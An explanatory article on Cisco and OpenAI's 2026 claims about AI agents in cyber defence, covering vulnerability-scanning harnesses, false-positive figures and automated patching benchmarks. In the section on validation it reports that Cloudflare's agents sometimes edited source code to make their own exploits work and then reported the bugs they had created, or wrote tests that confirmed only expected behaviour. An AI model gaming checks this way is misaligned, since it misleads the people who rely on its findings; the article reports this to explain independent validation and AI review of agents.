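# Cisco and OpenAI on the role of AI agents in cyber defence

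## What did Cisco and OpenAI say in June 2026?

In June 2026, security leaders from Cisco and OpenAI publicly argued that AI agents are changing how organisations defend their computers. Cisco is an American company that makes networking equipment, such as switches and routers, and sells security products. OpenAI develops AI models, including the ones behind ChatGPT. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to do things like run commands or edit code. The speakers said that agents already find flaws in software and help to fix them, and will soon do much of the work of responding to attacks.

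### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. In an invented example, an office router has a web page where staff can download its logs. When someone types a file name, such as monday.log, the router's software adds it to the address of the log folder and sends back the file at that address. The programmer left out a check that the file is inside the log folder. In a file address, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a request for ../passwords returns the router's password file from the folder above.

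That request is an exploit, meaning code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. If the manufacturer's engineers find it before an attacker does, the company can write a patch, a permanent change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Otherwise, the company may learn of the flaw only after a break-in. Here the patch could be a line or two of code that refuses any file name leading outside the log folder. Before releasing it, the engineers run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken working features or brought back an old flaw. One test would check that the software still returns monday.log, and another that it refuses the dotted request.

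A published patch protects customers only once they install it. Until then, it helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see which lines changed. Installation is slow because some systems need a full reboot and others need several tests before an IT team will accept the change, as Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026) explained. The office with the faulty router may well wait for the weekend, because a restart disconnects everyone. The patch gap is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of its patch on the systems at risk.

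On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation is shrinking from weeks to days or hours, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Cisco (2026), which sells protection for this interval, had said in a press release three weeks earlier that it was minutes.

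If the exploit gets through, the security operations centre (SOC) should notice. The SOC is the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them. In the router's case, the SOC might see a request with odd dots in it from an unfamiliar address, then an administrator's login from the same address an hour later. An analyst has to decide whether this is an attack or a colleague logging in while on holiday. If it is an attack, the analyst has to find out what else the intruder accessed, block the address and change the passwords.

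Software has helped people search for flaws for decades, mostly through static analysis, in which a scanner checks source code against fixed rules without running it. One rule might flag every place where text from a user ends up in a file address. It would catch the log page, but it would also flag every other page that handles file names, even where an earlier line has already checked them, and a person would have to review all the warnings. In a blog post on 2 June, Cisco wrote that such tools often gave one useful finding for every 10,000 warnings, though the post was promoting a replacement for them.

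An agent can do the same job more like a human tester. It reads the code for the log page, traces the file name back to see whether anything checks it, starts a copy of the router's software in a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach or change) and sends the dotted request. If the password file comes back, the flaw is real. If the request fails, the agent can try writing the dots in another form. It can then edit the code, compile it, run the tests and repeat until they pass. In a customer story of 27 May, OpenAI (2026) described Codex, its coding agent, working through loops of this kind on Cisco's software. Unlike a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time, an agent with the same instructions may take different steps on different days, and some of those steps may be unwanted.

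### The session in Las Vegas

The companies made their case on Wednesday 3 June at Cisco Live, Cisco's customer conference in Las Vegas. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, spoke with Anthony Grieco, its chief security and trust officer, and Drew Hintz, who leads product security at OpenAI. Cisco's head of communications, Steve Clayton, moderated, according to the fullest account of the conversation, Reframed's *When your security team has to trust the machine*.

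The session was a company event, and Cisco has continued to use it for promotion. On 24 June it posted the recording, *Trust in the AI era* (2026), which runs just over 32 minutes. A separate Cisco web page presents the talk alongside an invitation to assess "how ready" the reader's network is. BizTech published an early write-up, *AI Could Help Security Teams Move Faster, Say Cisco and OpenAI Leaders* (2026), two days after the session, on a page that also promotes Cisco and the technology reseller CDW.

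Mitchell (2026) summarised the claims for the trade press in *Cisco and OpenAI outline AI's growing role in cyber defence*, which ran on a ChannelLife site on 29 June and on IT Brief New Zealand on 30 June. The article quotes Grieco on a scan that Cisco had "announced yesterday", which makes the scan look like news from that week, but Grieco was talking about the blog post of 2 June.

### What each company sells

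Cisco sells several of the things the speakers recommended. Its catalogue in June included AI Defense, which guards against the risks that AI systems bring into a company; tools for an "agentic SOC"; and Live Protect, which shields some Cisco equipment from newly found vulnerabilities while it runs. The day before the session, Cisco unveiled Cloud Control, a platform on which people and agents run a customer's network together. Codex is built into Cloud Control Studio, the part of the platform where customers make their own apps. UC Today's *Cisco overhauls its infrastructure stack as the agentic AI race heats up* gave late 2026 as the target for Studio's release.

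Cisco is also OpenAI's customer. OpenAI says that Cisco's engineers used Codex to write most of AI Defense, and that their feedback helped it prepare Codex for other large companies. OpenAI earns money when organisations give work to agents that run on its models, whether they buy from OpenAI or through a company like Cisco. Two days before the video was published, OpenAI opened a programme that lets security vendors build GPT-5.5, with special access for security work, into their own products (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* lists Cisco as a member. In November the two companies released Shirudo, a joint open-source project that uses AI to make temporary protections for unpatched Linux systems. *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux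 Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) noted that it was not yet ready for production use.

Cisco also works with Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. It was a charter member of both companies' cyber defence programmes, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In November, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that Cisco would add an Anthropic model to AI Defense as well. Cisco therefore has little reason to favour OpenAI's models over Anthropic's, but it has a strong interest in customers believing that defence now requires models of this class.

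The models under discussion in June were OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Both were frontier models, the most capable AI models available at the time, and both were open only to approved users. Cisco's guidance *Shields up* recounts that AI companies had begun restricting their strongest models early in 2026 because of the security risks. OpenAI replaced its preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber with a more capable full release on 22 June, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cisco has since been testing two newer OpenAI models, Daybreak Blue and Red, in its scanners, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. The speakers' claims about what agents can do therefore apply to models that newer ones have surpassed.

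### The claims

The three executives described work their companies had done and also made arguments and forecasts. The press accounts do not clearly separate the two.

**Agents find and fix flaws at scale.** Grieco made this point, mostly by reporting work Cisco had already done. Grieco said security teams have tended to act as governance bodies that find problems and ask others to fix them. Cisco's team now uses AI to find vulnerabilities, draft patches and run regression tests, and it has automated red teaming, which means attacking its own products to find weak points. Grieco said 1.8 billion lines of code had been scanned in eight weeks. (Reframed printed 1.1 billion, but Cisco's own post and the other two press accounts give 1.8 billion.) By the autumn, Cisco's *From Flashlight to Floodlight* was reporting 6.7 billion lines scanned and 4,000 security fixes.

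The accounts differ on how much of this happens without people. Grieco called the system "fully automated", and Reframed described pipelines that start repairs without anyone asking. BizTech reported that the AI proposes fixes in some cases and that developers can review them, and it quoted Grieco as saying that the security team works "with product teams to help get them fixed". According to the blog post, AI and human experts validate each finding. "Fully automated" therefore seems to describe the search more accurately than the repair.

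Hintz argued that if an organisation really trusts its guardrails, "then we can trust the agents to actually take more actions", contrary to the usual complaint that guardrails slow people down. A guardrail is any control that keeps an agent within what its operator wants. It can be trained into the model or imposed from outside, and Hintz wanted both kinds. The argument relies on a point Patel made, that people who don't trust agents won't give them work.

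The reasoning is sound but limited. An agent allowed only to read the router's code can report the hole in the log page. If it is also allowed to install the patch, it could close the hole overnight or take the whole office offline, so a sensible manager would want limits in place first. This explains what trustworthy guardrails would make possible, but we would need evidence of how today's guardrails perform to know whether they deserve that trust.

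**AI should check AI.** Hintz supported this with an example from OpenAI. Early versions of Codex required an engineer to approve each action. People soon tired of this and switched to a mode that approved everything, which left them with less oversight. OpenAI then built Auto Review, a second agent that decides whether a proposed action should go ahead. It learned from what OpenAI's engineers had approved and refused, and the developers adjusted the security policy along with the model. Grieco said Cisco similarly instructs its agents to question each other's output.

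Auto Review exists, and it is plausible that the older method of asking users to click "allow" fails when they have to do it repeatedly. The claim that Auto Review judges well is still only an argument. Press accounts of the session give no figures for how often it allows harmful actions or blocks harmless ones.

Patel expanded on this with a group of journalists later that day. An agent with a person "in" the loop waits for approval before acting, while an agent with a person "on" the loop acts as the person watches and can step in. Patel expected constant approvals to become too slow, but wanted them as the default until an agent has a track record. Reframed's *Enterprises want AI Agents* reports his proposal that the platform could offer to stop requiring approval after, for example, fifty runs of the same task.

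**Providers can cut off malicious users.** Hintz argued that AI companies have an advantage over attackers because they can spot people misusing frontier models and remove their access before they strike again. Mitchell gives no numbers or cases to support this claim. The argument applies only to models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can't cut off an attacker who has downloaded a model and runs it privately.

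**Smaller organisations will gain expert protection within three years.** Hintz made this forecast, the boldest claim on the stage, saying that "everyone is going to have their own cybersecurity experts in a machine". Hintz gave the example of a local school district, which can't hire top security engineers. Attackers had compromised the school of Hintz's children about a year earlier. Patel added that a chain of suppliers and customers is only as secure as its weakest member, so protecting small organisations would help large ones too. Grieco was more guarded, and worried that uneven adoption could leave some organisations behind.

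Grieco also forecast that agents in the SOC would watch systems continuously, pick out anomalies and respond on their own. Grieco gave figures from Cisco's own work on code scanning, but the press accounts include none for agents in the SOC.

Hintz said that most people who avoid agents do so because they distrust them, but warned that anyone who doesn't become "dexterous" with them "will inherently be less secure". Patel repeated the point to the journalists, arguing that AI will become the main way to detect and counter attacks that use AI.

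That makes it a forecast based on an argument, and "inherently" is too strong. The danger in holding back depends on how fast attackers adopt the same tools, a condition included in Mitchell's summary but missing from the quotation. It also depends on what else an organisation does. Hintz and Grieco both said that the basics still matter, naming multifactor authentication, dividing networks into separate zones, and patch management. A company that neglects these will be exposed with or without agents. Reframed raised the opposite risk, that an organisation without the staff to audit what its agents did, and why, gains capability it cannot control. A school district with no security engineers, for example, would face this risk as soon as it started using agents.

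## How did Cisco scan 1.8 billion lines of code, and what does the figure show?

One claim from Las Vegas is that Cisco scanned 1.8 billion lines of its own code, in more than 25 programming languages, in eight weeks. According to an article reposted on longform.social, a single Catalyst switch or Cisco firewall contains 50 to 100 million lines, so the scan covered as much code as 18 to 36 such products contain.

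Cisco gives most of the credit to its harness, the software that supplies a model with tasks, tools and context and checks its results. The company built its security researchers' notes, test systems and methods for setting priorities into the harness. It has also published a design for such harnesses, which describes in some detail how a search works.

### Why a model needs a harness

Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* says that every security team with access to a frontier model has at least once given it a project's source code and asked it to find the bugs. The result is usually a mix of sharp observations and invented flaws, and the team can't tell what the model missed or when the search is finished.

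Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gives the mechanical reasons. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, started with about 450 lines of instructions that directed a model through one repository (the store of a project's source code). About an hour into an audit, the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, and the model lost track of bugs it had found earlier. After a crash, the audit had to start again from nothing. The model also couldn't see the other programs that used the code it was auditing, and Cloudflare found more bugs than one might expect where programs connect.

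A harness works around these limits by splitting the job into hundreds of small investigations and storing the results in a database outside the model. Cloudflare has each agent use less than a quarter of its context window.

### From a folder of code to a report

Cisco released its design, the Foundry Security Spec, in May 2026. A team gives the spec to a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code, which builds a harness to suit the team's systems. Techzine's *Cisco open sources Foundry Security Spec for CISO ready agents* explained that Cisco did not release its own code because it is too closely tied to the company's infrastructure to help anyone else. The spec has eight core agent roles, five optional ones and about 130 requirements. It comes with eleven principles, each of which Cisco traces to a failure in its own production systems.

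Cisco's announcement names the roles but describes few of them. In *plan(seed-sentinel-security-eval): seed Cisco foundry-security-spec as Sentinel capability*, a developer who posts on GitHub as jankneumann (2026) adapts the spec for another project and describes what each role does. The adaptation departs from Cisco's design in places.

The Orchestrator assigns work and keeps the other agents running. The Indexer builds a searchable index of the code. With the office router from earlier, whose log page would send back the password file, an agent could use the index to look up every function that handles a file name without reading the whole project. The Cartographer documents how the parts of the software fit together and what that means for security. The Coverage-Guide turns the evaluation's aim into a checklist and tracks how much of it the agents have completed.

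The Detector then looks for suspicious code in two ways. A language model checks every function against a set of written rules from CodeGuard, a project Cisco started to make AI coding assistants write safer code. One rule might require software to keep any file name from a user inside the intended folder. Exploratory agents also look for problems that no rule describes. In the router, one of them might notice that the log page refuses dots in a file name, but a later step decodes the name a second time and lets them back in.

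When an exploratory agent finds a real flaw that the rules missed, the harness records the gap, which leads to a new or revised rule for the next scan. Coding assistants can load the same rules, so the next programmer to make this mistake may get a warning while typing.

Up to this point the harness has produced only suspicions. The Triager gives each one a verdict, and jankneumann's version has five possible verdicts. Suspicions marked "true positive" or "needs review" go on to people, while false positives, flaws that don't apply to the product and code-quality issues stay in internal storage. Whatever the model's confidence, a suspicion counts as a finding only if it comes with evidence that a program can check, such as references to code that exists.

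The Validator tries the attack on a running copy of the software, in this case by sending the dotted request. It works independently of the agent that flagged the suspected flaw, and only the Validator can mark a flaw as exploited. This stage appears to be optional in the adaptation, so the final report could include findings that no successful attack has confirmed.

The independence matters because Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their own exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that confirmed only expected behaviour, such as that a command for executing programs executes programs. Cloudflare now runs each test against the untouched code and has an isolated agent try to disprove the finding. A different model later judges the findings that remain. Quality improved most when Cloudflare gave the searching agents a sandbox where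 they could build and crash small pieces of a program.

Many agents searching the same code will also report the same flaw many times. The *Sentinel Constitution*, the part of jankneumann's adaptation that holds the eleven principles, identifies a finding by the file, the name of the function or other piece of code, and the type of flaw. It doesn't use line numbers, so the harness still recognises an old finding after someone edits the file around it.

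This doesn't help when two findings in different files have the same cause. Cloudflare had 13,841 findings from 145 repositories, and checking every pair would take about 96 million comparisons. Ordinary code therefore shortlists findings that share files, functions or unusual terms, and an agent then judges whether one fix would close several of them.

The Reporter writes up the remaining findings, and Cisco wants a person to make the final decision. The search ends when the agents have reached the operator's minimum coverage and new findings are too rare to justify the cost, though the code can still contain flaws at that point.

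Cisco's *Cyber Defense Brief* describes the spec as a product of the company's internal scanning. Outsiders can use the spec to build a harness with the same general structure, but they can't repeat Cisco's scan because the program that ran it and most of the code it searched are private.

### Eight years in eight weeks

Eight years is about 416 weeks, so finishing in eight weeks would be a 52-fold speed-up. Cisco timed the eight weeks, but the eight years is its estimate of how long its own security research team would have needed. Cisco's blog post doesn't call this an estimate, but the description of *Eight Years to Eight Weeks* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Mayer Brown with Cisco's Eric Wenger, does. flyingpenguin's *Cisco’s Mythos Post Throws Anthropic Under the Bus*, a hostile blog post, objected that "Nobody worked eight years" and that Cisco never explained how it reached the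 number. The objection is fair, since assuming a slower team produces a larger speed-up.

To cover 1.8 billion lines in eight years, a team would have to read 225 million lines a year, or about 865,000 every working day. Each member of a 100-person team would have to read some 8,700 lines a day, or about 170 printed pages. Nobody reads code closely at that pace, so the eight-year estimate presumably assumes that the researchers would have used automated tools or skimmed much of the code.

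Without AI agents, Cisco's security teams would never have started scanning all 1.8 billion lines. Cisco's post says that teams used to choose the riskiest parts of a product and leave the rest, knowing it contained bugs. The main gain is that the agents have now checked code that nobody would otherwise have looked at. This could be worth more than the time saved, but the 52-fold figure doesn't measure it.

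"Scanned" can also mean very different amounts of effort. Cisco's post gives a total number of lines but doesn't indicate how hard the agents looked at each one, and a line that one rule checked once counts the same as a line that an agent attacked for an hour. At Cloudflare, a full scan of a complex repository can take hours, and the longest took just over 14. Cloudflare runs such scans only periodically because of the cost, nearly all of which goes on the hunt itself.

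Cisco tested the harness with six frontier models and argues that the method therefore doesn't depend on any one of them. As flyingpenguin pointed out, Cisco published no results for the individual models. Cloudflare found that different models caught different shares of the bugs in the same target. The harness may well run on any of the six, but a buyer would still want to know which one finds the most bugs.

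### What "under 3%" counts

A false positive is an alarm about a flaw that isn't there. Cisco's false positive rate of under 3% appears to be the share of reported findings that aren't real vulnerabilities, which would mean fewer than 30 false reports in every 1,000. Statisticians normally define the rate as the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Cisco can hardly mean this, because 3% of 1.8 billion mostly harmless lines would be about 54 million false alarms.

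Cisco contrasts this with older static analysis tools, which produce one useful finding per 10,000 warnings. At that ratio, a team would have to review 9.7 million warnings to get 970 useful findings, which no team could do.

According to flyingpenguin, the two figures can't be compared because the older one is a precision (the share of alarms that are right) and Cisco's is a false positive rate. Under the textbook definition of a false positive rate, comparing them would be a serious mistake. But if Cisco's rate is a share of findings, it converts easily to a precision, and the old tools were right 0.01% of the time and the new system at least 97% of the time.

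The comparison has a different weakness because its two numbers come from different stages of the work. The 10,000 warnings are a tool's unchecked output, whereas other agents and people had already checked Cisco's findings. A fair comparison would use either the Detector's unchecked output or the static analysis warnings that remained after experts had sorted them. The older ratio also seems to describe a bad case, since Cisco wrote only that such tools "often" produced it.

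It also matters who rejected the 3%. Flyingpenguin says the rate is "clearly" a measure of people filtering the machine's output. Cisco says a "hybrid of AI and human expertise" validates each finding, which could mean two things. Cisco's experts may have rejected fewer than 3% of the findings the agents sent them, which would be an impressive result for the harness. Or the experts may have filtered the findings first, and product engineers then rejected fewer than 3% of what remained, in which case much of the credit belongs to the experts. In the second case, a company that wants to build such a system would also have to hire the experts.

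Another company's experience supports the idea that a harness reduces false alarms. F5, which sells equipment for managing and protecting web traffic, scanned its own code and found that false positives initially held it back more than the models did. F5's *Securing our code with frontier AI* reports that the false-positive rate fell after the company invested in harnesses that verify findings.

### The flaws a scan misses

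A low false positive rate doesn't show how many flaws a scan missed. Suppose two harnesses scan a product that contains 1,000 vulnerabilities, and both have a false positive rate of 3%. The first produces 100 reports, of which 97 are real, so it misses 903 vulnerabilities. The second produces 1,000 reports, of which 970 are real, so it misses 30.

Strict checking can make the problem worse. A harness that discards every suspected flaw without a working exploit will raise few false alarms, but it will also discard real flaws that its agents failed to reproduce. Cloudflare accepts this risk and treats a suspicion without a working proof as fake. It tunes its searching agents to over-report at first, so that minor flaws that might combine into something worse get a second look.

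Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real product, so nobody can directly count the ones a scan missed, and Cloudflare refuses to give a figure for its own system. Instead it checks whether repeated runs over the same code find new bugs, and they do. With Cloudflare's original instructions, a single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and tended to find the simpler ones. Cisco's June post has no comparable information, so we can't tell from it how many vulnerabilities remain in the 1.8 billion lines.

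One solution is to plant flaws and see how many the system finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Cisco's *Lean AI Cyber Defense Blueprint* summarises the 2025 results. The systems analysed 54 million lines of real-world code and found most of the planted flaws, taking about 45 minutes on average to patch each one. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws.

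The contest covered about 3% as much code as Cisco's scan, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could count the misses. In its post, Cisco credits the contest with preparing the way for its own work but doesn't mention testing its harness against a known number of flaws.

### From lines scanned to flaws fixed

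Cisco's June figures also left out a more basic number, the total vulnerabilities found. The Register's *Cisco sings Mythos' praises* (2026) made this its main point. Grieco hadn't said how many flaws the models found or whether Cisco had fixed them all, and the company didn't respond to the publication's questions.

Cisco had some reason not to publish a count of the flaws it found. Announcing a large number before customers have patches tells attackers where to look, and Cisco was about to change how it discloses flaws. Still, without a count, readers in June knew how much code Cisco had searched and roughly how often the search raised false alarms, but not how many flaws it had found.

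On 5 August, Cisco patched seven classes of flaws that AI models had helped to find in IOS XE, the operating system on many of its routers and switches. *A 9.8 Bug, No Workaround, and Only One Way Out* (2026), on the site of the security vendor Secure.com, reports that one of them scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and that customers could remove it only by updating. No attacker was known to have used any of them. The scans had evidently found more than minor flaws, although seven classes could include almost any number of individual flaws.

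Cisco's later post gives a fuller answer, reporting 6.7 billion lines scanned and 4,000 security fixes. Cisco's blog listing shows no date for the post but places it above the June posts, and it was online by 27 November 2026. Cisco probably published it in October or November, because its title refers to six months of frontier AI and the eight-week scan began in early April.

The 4,000 fixes are better evidence than any of the June figures, because each one means Cisco thought something was worth changing, while a count of scanned lines shows only that a model was run on them. The fixes average one for every 1.7 million lines, or between 30 and 60 for a product the size of a Catalyst switch.

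The number of lines is less informative. It is 3.7 times the June total, but Cisco had also been scanning for about three times as long. Assuming that the new total includes the old one and that the six months run from April, Cisco averaged about 258 million lines a week, only modestly above the 225 million in the first eight weeks.

It's also unclear what the additional 4.9 billion lines are. Cisco had described the first scan as already running "across the breadth" of its portfolio. They might be products that the first scan skipped, older versions still in use, or the same code scanned again with newer models. Rescanning the same code would be useful, given what Cloudflare found about repeated runs, but the 6.7 billion would then overstate how much software Cisco has covered.

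The 4,000 fixes may not correspond to 4,000 vulnerabilities, because one fix may close several findings, and one flaw in shared code may need a separate fix in each product that uses it. The headline figures also do not show how severe the flaws were or how many of the fixes customers have installed.

### What other companies found

Palo Alto Networks, a security company that competes with Cisco, published more useful numbers in May. The Register reported that Palo Alto spent a month scanning more than 130 products with frontier models, including Mythos. The company disclosed 26 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), which covered 75 underlying problems. It normally discloses fewer than five a month, so this was at least a fivefold increase.

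Palo Alto's comparison has the same purpose as Cisco's eight-year figure, but its baseline comes from the company's past disclosures, and anyone can look up the CVEs. It also has limits, because a company decides how to group its flaws into CVEs and should expect to find more flaws by any method if it searches much harder than usual for a month.

Anthropic's total is far larger. In May it announced that about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each, according to Axios. Cisco was one of those organisations, but the total doesn't show how many it found.

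Broadcom, which makes chips and business software, published no counts, but it described how its results changed with its method. *What We Learned Testing Frontier AI Security Models Against Our Own Code* describes how the company's infrastructure software group gave the models source code and asked them to find vulnerabilities. The team's first impression was "impressive but not groundbreaking". Most of the findings were real, but an attacker couldn't have exploited them in the software as customers run it.

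That first attempt shows how much a false positive rate depends on definitions. Broadcom's rate might have looked excellent if it had counted every genuine defect as a success, but most of the same reports would have been false alarms if it had counted only flaws that an attacker could use. Cisco's "under 3%" could be based on either standard or one in between, since its post doesn't define what counts as a real finding.

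Broadcom then changed the set-up but kept the same models. In addition to the source code, it gave them a description of the likely threats to each component and a live environment for testing possible flaws. It required a working exploit and a proposed fix for every flaw they reported. It also told the models that it didn't believe them and would reject anything they couldn't prove. After this, the group made discoveries at "an increased order of magnitude", including some that it thought human researchers would probably never have made.

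Broadcom's account supports Cisco's view that what surrounds a model matters as much as the model, and Broadcom has a different product line. But the account isn't a controlled test. Broadcom changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them helped, and its team had gained several weeks of practice by the end. Like Cisco, Broadcom also has a commercial interest, since its advice to customers includes moving to the latest versions of their vendors' software.

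Broadcom was most struck that some models could combine two or three minor flaws into a single serious attack. Security teams normally rate flaws one at a time and put off fixing those that score low, so they could easily leave all the flaws in such an attack unfixed. A harness that keeps minor findings in internal storage may lead to the same result. Foundry has an optional role for such combinations, the Attack-Mapper, but jankneumann's adaptation advises against including it in a first build.

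Better searching also creates more work for the people who handle what it finds. Cloudflare's 13,841 findings include flaws that attackers could use at once, flaws that its live systems don't currently expose, and reports filed against the wrong component. A second set of agents sorts them by checking how each service runs. Writing fixes is now the slowest part of Cloudflare's system, and a person has to review each fix before it is applied.

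## Can agents fix the flaws they find?

Agents can write a working patch for most of the flaws in published tests, but telling which patches work is harder. Repairs have also fallen behind discoveries. Cisco wrote in a blog post that fixing flaws as fast as AI now finds them is "an unrealistic task today".

### From exploit to reviewed patch

An agent starts an automated repair by reproducing the flaw. If the dotted request gets the password file from a copy of the office router's software, the agent keeps that request as a test.

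An exploit request can fail because the software never started or the agent wrote the test badly, and a system that doesn't check for this would then record the flaw as fixed. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that classifies each exploit as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. If its agent can't reproduce a flaw, the system reports a failure and doesn't attempt a patch.

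The agent then looks for the cause, which may be in a different part of the code from the failure. *AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads Markdown text. It crashed in one file partly because code in another file had set aside memory without clearing out old data. In the router, the log page might call a shared function that builds file addresses for several pages. A patch to that function would protect them all.

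Once the agent has a likely cause, it revises the code until the dotted request fails. It then runs the regression tests, and a person reviews any patch that passes.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a step between the exploit and the review. Its system removes the patch and confirms that the exploit works again, which makes it less likely that the exploit had failed for some unrelated reason. All 23 patches passed this check, and half of them changed eight lines or fewer. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the patches were correct. Only 11 of the 23 flaws came from an independent project, and the results came from the agent's own record of what it had run.

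*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the exploit and passes the existing tests, but such a patch can still be wrong.

### How a wrong patch passes its tests

Suppose the agent makes the router refuse any file name that contains "../". The exploit fails, monday.log still downloads and every test passes. An attacker who encodes the dots may still get the password file, because the patch blocks only one way of writing the request and the router still doesn't check the folder.

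Human programmers make this mistake too. Iranmanesh and colleagues trace a case in plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use for tasks such as unpacking archives. An archive could contain a file named ../escape.txt, which the library would write outside the destination folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path begins with the folder's path. If the folder is /tmp/x/target, the check correctly rejects /tmp/x/escape.txt but accepts /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f, which is in a different folder whose path begins with the same characters. In 2025 the developers fixed this by including the slash after "target" in the comparison.

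P2Patch looks for such gaps by attacking each new patch. After one agent has blocked the original exploit, another tries to exploit the same flaw in a different way. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, it succeeded in 41% of runs. Each successful attack becomes another test that the patch has to pass.

The researchers also tested the patches on attacks that neither agent had seen. Patches that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote in a single pass blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the projects' official patches block, and P2Patch's blocked 84.7%. Of the attacks that get past the official patches, Claude Code's patches blocked 42.1% and P2Patch's blocked 62.5%. Attacking the patch helps, but P2Patch's patches still missed about 15% of the attacks that human-written patches block.

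A patch can also fix one place and miss others. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server in which several functions build file paths from what a user types. An attacker needs only one of them to be unsafe, so the defender has to repair every one. The defender can't turn off downloads either, because people use a file server to download files. Deleting the router's log page would stop the exploit just as reliably, and a regression test would fail only if it used that page.

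According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), expert review usually catches patches that treat only the symptom, but it takes too much labour to keep up with today's backlogs. More thorough tests catch more of these patches, but not all. In *SecProbe* (2026), by Luo, Huang and colleagues, an expert reviewed 100 patches that had passed hidden tests, including attacks, and judged eight incomplete.

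### Repair without a description of the flaw

CWE-bench is the broadest of these tests, which measure whether agents can find and fix a flaw without help. It is named after the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness. Its 250 tasks span eight programming languages and cover 185 of those types, from missing access checks to memory errors.

For each task, the researchers planted new vulnerabilities in a real open-source project. The agent gets the code, along with a description of the system and the attacks it might face. Nobody tells the agent what kind of weakness to look for, where it is or how many places need fixing. It has an hour and no internet access. A program then runs exploits for the planted flaws and tests whether the original features still work. The agent passes only if the exploits fail and the features work, so it can't pass by switching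 off the vulnerable feature.

The researchers ran eleven agents four times on every task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of its attempts and solving 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, the figures were 64.2% and 72.8%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of its attempts at about four cents each, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5.

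Extra tries help Opus 5.5 surprisingly little, raising its success rate from 67% with one try to 79% with four. If every try had an independent 67% chance of success, all four would fail only about 1% of the time (0.33⁴), and it would solve about 99% of the tasks. The table compares its results with those expected if tries were independent.

| Result over four tries | Tasks expected if every try had the same chance | Actual tasks |
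|---|---|---|
| Passed all four | 51 | 132 |
| Passed one to three | 196 | 66 |
| Passed none | 3 | 52 |

The 67% is therefore an average over two very different groups of tasks. Opus 5.5 repaired more than half of the projects every time and failed on about a fifth every time. Running the same agent again does little to fix a flaw it doesn't recognise or understand.

Another try helped with the 66 tasks with mixed results, but only because the benchmark's hidden tests identified the good patches. A company with four different patches for its router and no hidden tests would have to work out which one was right.

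Using different agents helps more. The three agents with the highest pass rates each solved 193 to 198 tasks, and together they solved 226. Twenty tasks were not solved by any of the eleven agents. The best agent also varied by type of weakness. GPT-6 Astra passed 79.5% of its attempts on cryptography and secrets handling, while no agent passed 60% of its attempts on logins and sessions.

These results are good evidence that agents can do the whole job on real code. But planted flaws may differ from natural ones, and the 185 types are about a fifth of the 956 in the current list. An attempt also counted as a failure if the model's provider refused the request on safety grounds. The scores may therefore understate what some models could do, although a refusal still leaves a defender without a patch.

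Scores are much lower on SecProbe, a harder test. Each of its 353 programs contains three to seven vulnerabilities, and the agent has to repair all of them without breaking anything. The best result was 28.33%, from the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which came last on CWE-bench with 42%. SecProbe tested a different and mostly older group of models, so the two rankings aren't comparable, but GLM-5.3's two scores show how much a pass rate depends on the tasks.

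Most failures in SecProbe were partial repairs. The programs scored an average of 44.5 points out of 100 before the agents began, and between 51 and 76 afterwards, depending on the agent. Partial repairs make a product safer, but an attacker can still exploit the remaining flaws.

### Repair with a description

A repair agent often starts from somebody else's report. Fu and colleagues tested this kind of repair on SEC-bench, a collection of 300 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. For each bug, their system, AgenticRepair, receives a short description, an input that makes the program crash, and a crash report from a sanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program misuses memory. The report lists the functions that were running when the error occurred.

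AgenticRepair divides the diagnosis among three agents. One follows data through the code, another runs the program and examines the crash, and the third reads the project's history to find out when and why the faulty code appeared. They pass their notes to a fourth agent, which writes a patch, rebuilds the program, runs the crashing input again and revises the patch if necessary.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, AgenticRepair fixed 220 of the 300 flaws, or 73%. A simpler agent using the same model fixed 134, or 44.7%. Dividing the work among agents seems to explain much of the difference. On the 200 flaws the researchers studied more closely, AgenticRepair's success rate fell from 75% to 30.5% when a single agent did all the work. Leaving out any one of the three sets of notes lowered the rate by at most two percentage points.

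The model mattered too. Of the same 200 flaws, the smaller GPT-5-mini fixed 50% and the smallest, GPT-5-nano, only 10%. The results support Cisco's view that the harness matters, but not the idea that models are interchangeable.

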